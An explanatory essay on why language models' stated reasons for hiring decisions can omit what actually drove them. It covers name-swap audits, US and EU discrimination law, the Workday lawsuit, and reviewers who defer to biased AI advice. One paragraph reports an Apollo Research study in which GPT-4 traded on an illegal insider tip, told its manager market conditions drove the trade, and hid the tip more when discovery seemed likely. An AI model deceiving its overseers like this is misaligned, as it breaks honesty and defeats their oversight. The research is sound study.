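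Training can also narrow the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length, mentioned the professor's influence much more often. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the correlation between the influence models predicted a factor would have and its actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66 after further training. If a model can learn to report what affects its answers, how models work does not make omitting it unavoidable. Ordinary training may never have required such reports.

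Models probably still copy the wording of their explanations from people. Claude described carrying the 1 because that is how people explain addition, and a model rejecting a loan cites the debt ratio because lenders do. The gap can explain why the real cause is missing, but not why the reason given in its place is so similar to one a loan officer would give.

Researchers could test this by training a base model to prefer applicants whose surnames have an even number of letters, then asking it to explain its choices. Human writing has no custom of hiding such a preference, and raters would have had no chance to penalize admitting it. If the model still cited experience and education instead, the omission could not be attributed to human prejudice or tact. If it mentioned the surnames but not an equally strong preference for one race, copying people or post-training would be the more likely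 cause, and repeating the test after post-training could help distinguish the two.

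## Where the comparison with human decision-makers fails

A researcher cannot rerun the invented manager's decision with the woman's name changed, because he remembers rejecting her, and people tend to keep a second verdict consistent with the first, as the students who read about both Tyrone and Chip did. A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it supplies a record. If an employer has saved the instructions, the application and the exact version of the model, a researcher can rerun last year's case thousands of times with one word changed.

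### One word changed

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a trivial change such as a missing comma can alter a model's answer, so a decision that changes when the name Todd is replaced with Tamika may have nothing to do with race. They want researchers to measure this sensitivity separately before drawing conclusions from such a change.

Arbitrary flips in a model's answer are a good reason to distrust any single pair, but they largely cancel out in an average over thousands of pairs. If the Black names in a test are rarer than the White ones, the model may be responding to rarity rather than race. Auditors therefore need many names for each group and a control like Abdullah and Orji's, which compared the effect of dialect with the effect of liking red or blue.

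Rerunning a case is also possible only if someone has kept the model. A vendor can replace its model overnight, and the old one may then be unavailable, whereas a court can still call a manager to testify after they have moved to another firm.

### Reasons written before the answer

People in hiring experiments usually announced a choice and then explained it, though their justifications may have begun to form earlier. A model often writes its reasons before its verdict, so asking for reasons could change the verdict. The verdict could be fairer if writing the reasons makes the model weigh the qualifications, or less fair if the model's preference shapes the reasons and they then influence the verdict.

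*Small Changes, Big Impact*, from March 2026, tested this on 18 models. The researchers wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that pointed to a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background. One Malay version, for example, mentioned volunteering at a mosque. In one task, the models chose between a résumé with this section and the same résumé without it. In the other, they scored every version out of 100. The models did both tasks twice, once giving only the verdict and once writing two or three sentences of explanation first.

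Chinese and Caucasian versions generally did best. With explanations, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the choices. In the scoring task, the average gap in how often groups reached the top score for a job rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. But some models became fairer, and chance could explain the split between those that improved and those that got worse.

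A second measure, based on how often each group reached the top score, rose more. All versions of a résumé had the same qualifications, so they should all have tied for the top score. The average group reached it for about 30 per cent of jobs without explanations and 24 per cent with them. The drop may only mean that models draw finer distinctions when they have to write about a candidate, which would reduce ties without harming one group more than another.

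Karvonen and Marks found that asking for a brief explanation reduced bias in three commercial models, though not when the prompt told the models to be highly selective. Asking for reasons can therefore change the decisions, but not in a predictable direction. An auditor who collects only yes-or-no answers has not tested how a product decides when it writes an assessment first.

Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the task. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. It often changed on algebra problems but seldom on school science questions. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks. Résumé screening is probably more like the science questions than the algebra problems.

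Auditors could test whether a model's written reasoning affects its verdict by swapping the reasoning between applicants. They would take what the model wrote about Todd Baker, change the name, insert it before the verdict on Tamika Williams, and see whether she now got Baker's result. If she did, the bias would be reaching the verdict through the text. The text would still not be a faithful explanation, because a name can influence which weaknesses the model writes about, and those sentences can then produce the rejection without the name ever appearing as a reason.

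The contrast with people is one of degree, because asking people for reasons can also change their judgements. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in 1991 that students who analysed why they liked jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams.

### Self-image and sanctions

A manager might avoid writing "I wanted a man" because he could lose his job and would have to think of himself as someone who discriminates. The first reason doesn't apply to a model, and nobody has shown that a model has a self-image to protect.

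Training has some of the same effect on models that sanctions have on people, because it can make answers that cite an applicant's race less likely. But a manager keeps quiet about race because he foresees trouble, whereas a model need not foresee anything, since training has already changed what it is likely to write. Training also favours coherent and agreeable text, which Herrewijnen and colleagues give as one reason why models' explanations are so convincing.

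Models can still respond to the risk of being caught when their instructions describe it. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors at Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader and gave it an illegal insider tip. It usually traded on the tip, then told its manager that it had based the decision on market conditions. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers made discovery seem more likely. In its private reasoning, it discussed the tip and the need to hide it, so its explanation to the manager was much closer to lying than to confabulation.

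The hiring results look different, because Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about the flipped decisions never mentioned race or gender. Models also leave out harmless influences, such as a doctor's position on a list. Neither fact rules out concealment, since a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its decision. A better test would vary how severe a penalty for discrimination the prompt describes. If models were hiding race to avoid the penalty, they should mention race less often as the penalty grew, but mention list position just as often.

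These differences have led to a dispute over whether the models' explanations should be called "confabulation". Bortolotti's definition requires only that an explanation be ill-grounded, not that it have a motive. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about that process. If they are right, even its correct explanations are ill-grounded.

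Describing a model's explanation as confabulation may wrongly imply that the model believes it, because people who confabulate believe their own stories. Applying the term to all of a model's explanations also assumes that the model never has access to the causes of its answers, and the experiments on trained self-report are evidence against this. The term is safest for particular explanations that researchers have shown to be ungrounded.

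### One bias at many employers

An applicant rejected by one biased manager can try another firm. The companies that Kline and colleagues tested differed widely in how much they discriminated, so some were much better prospects than others.

Suppose one manager in five would reject a woman because of her name, and she applies to ten firms. If the managers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her for this reason is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten firms use the same model, and there is a one-in-five chance that it would reject her because of her name. The chance that all ten firms reject her for this reason is then one in five. The expected number of such rejections is two in both cases, so an average over applicants and firms would not show the difference.

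Buying different models may not solve the problem. The 18 models in the Singapore experiment came from several developers, but their rankings of the groups agreed moderately to strongly (0.42 to 0.73, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Other audits have found models with opposite biases, so this agreement may not extend to other countries or cues.

A shared model also has an advantage, because its developer can correct a bias for every employer at once. Persuading thousands of managers to change is much harder, as the nearly flat trend in hiring discrimination suggests.

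### How courts test a stated reason

Since the Supreme Court decided *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* in 1973, American courts have used a three-step procedure to test employers' reasons. The Batson rule for jurors borrowed from it. An applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected for a job the employer kept trying to fill. The employer must then give a lawful reason and produce some evidence for it, but need not persuade the court. Finally, the applicant must show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

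The invented manager's record would help her, because his criteria changed whenever the candidates' strengths did. Lawyers commonly prove pretext by showing inconsistent explanations like his, better treatment of a similar man, or departures from the firm's usual procedure. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieve the employer's reason may infer discrimination from its falsity, but don't have to.

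Arguing pretext works best against an employer who is lying. Several federal appeals courts hold that a reason is not a pretext if the employer honestly believed it, even if it was mistaken. That rule may help a manager who sincerely thinks he chose based on education. The applicant can still argue that her sex was a motivating factor, but she needs evidence beyond his own account to show what influenced him.

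In sex discrimination cases, courts ask whether a woman would have been treated the same way if she had been a man. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described this test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An expert witness can run the test on a model using a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the person's sex. When the decision-maker is a human manager, the court can only imagine how he or she would have treated a man.

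### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Their argument starts from how hard it is to know why a person made a decision. A manager may hide his reasons or not know them, and questioning him will not settle which.

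An algorithm that ranks applicants leaves more to examine than a human decision-maker does. Its makers had to choose which outcome it would predict (such as future sales), which past cases it would learn from, and which facts about each applicant it could use. An investigator can examine each of these choices, and can also run the finished program on altered applications and measure the effect. Kleinberg and his co-authors say this is possible only if rules require firms to keep the data and the program and hand them over.

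The simplest cases fit the argument well. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes how the tutoring company iTutorGroup set its hiring software to automatically reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Anyone with access to the settings could have read the rule. According to the complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The company settled in 2023.

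The argument applies less neatly to language models because it concerned programs trained to predict a particular outcome. An employer that tells a general-purpose model to "find strong candidates" has not chosen the model's training data or defined success, and the developer did not train it on that employer's hires. Investigators therefore have less of a record to inspect. Rerunning altered applications still works, as does editing the model's internal race and gender directions, but the editing requires access to the model's weights.

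### Access to the software: Mobley v. Workday

Outsiders rarely have such access. An applicant usually sees only a rejection, the employer may not know how the software works, and the vendor has commercial reasons to keep that private. The leading American lawsuit over AI hiring tools concerns Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort applications. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Columbus' BIN 1230, reports that the plaintiffs cite testimony that more than 356 million applications went through the software in 2024.

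Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, in some cases within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have signalled his race. (Karvonen and Marks used the same college as a racial cue, but their models favoured its graduates.)

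Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs proceed on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. They must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. They don't have to show that a stated reason was a pretext, which helps applicants who never received a reason. Lin also accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

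In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin let applicants over 40 join the age claim. She treated the recommendation system as a single policy, even though employers might give its output different weight. This is a legal advantage of suing over shared software, since plaintiffs struggle to identify any common policy in the choices of hundreds of separate managers.

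In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability.

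Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

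Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over do not contain applicants' ages. A matched-application experiment would avoid this problem, because the expert could invent résumés that differed only in graduation year. But the experiment would require a working copy of the software with the employers' settings. The argument of Kleinberg and his co-authors therefore depends on what courts make vendors provide.

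### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, a right that American applicants generally lack. It covers decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications or assesses creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

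It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the EU AI Act, apparently including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But under Article 113, as amended in July, the sections that classify and regulate these high-risk systems do not apply to them until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

The experiments on stated reasons also show a weakness in this right. An employer could truthfully report that the system scored the applicant and that her short experience counted against her, even if she would have got the job under a man's name. Article 86 does not expressly require anyone to test whether changing the name would change the decision.

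European data protection law may provide more. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual test, but it covers only the data that the company says it used, so it could still miss an unacknowledged influence.

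### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep "full control and human oversight" of hiring. If reviewers corrected biased recommendations, a model's incomplete reasons would matter less.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so participants had to favour one group by choosing two of its members and one of the other's. They did the task once without help and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system.

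The researchers controlled the recommendations. They based the moderate bias towards White candidates on the preferences of three real embedding models, and also tested its reverse and two extreme versions. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
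|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no reliable racial preference without advice or with balanced advice, but they followed biased advice in either direction. When the bias was moderate, of the kind taken from real models, their choices reproduced it almost exactly. They detectably departed from the advice only when its bias was extreme, and then in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases.

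Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. For high-status jobs, advice that excluded White candidates made these participants 44.6 points less likely to favour White candidates than they were with no advice. Some may have noticed a problem without identifying it.

The design may make following the advice look worse than it was. With four equally good candidates and three places, participants had no strong reason to overrule the system, and using its recommendation to break the tie didn't lower the quality of their selection. The experiment doesn't show that reviewers would pass over a clearly better candidate on the system's recommendation. The participants were also online workers making imaginary hires, though real recruiters are often just as short of time.

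Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious links between race and status. They tended to make less stereotyped choices, by about 13 points in some comparisons, but none of the individual differences was statistically reliable.

The simulated system gave recommendations without reasons. Many products give both, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who reads that one candidate has an "outdated resume format" can confirm this by checking the file. The reviewer would have to run the application again under another name to discover that the same format was then acceptable.
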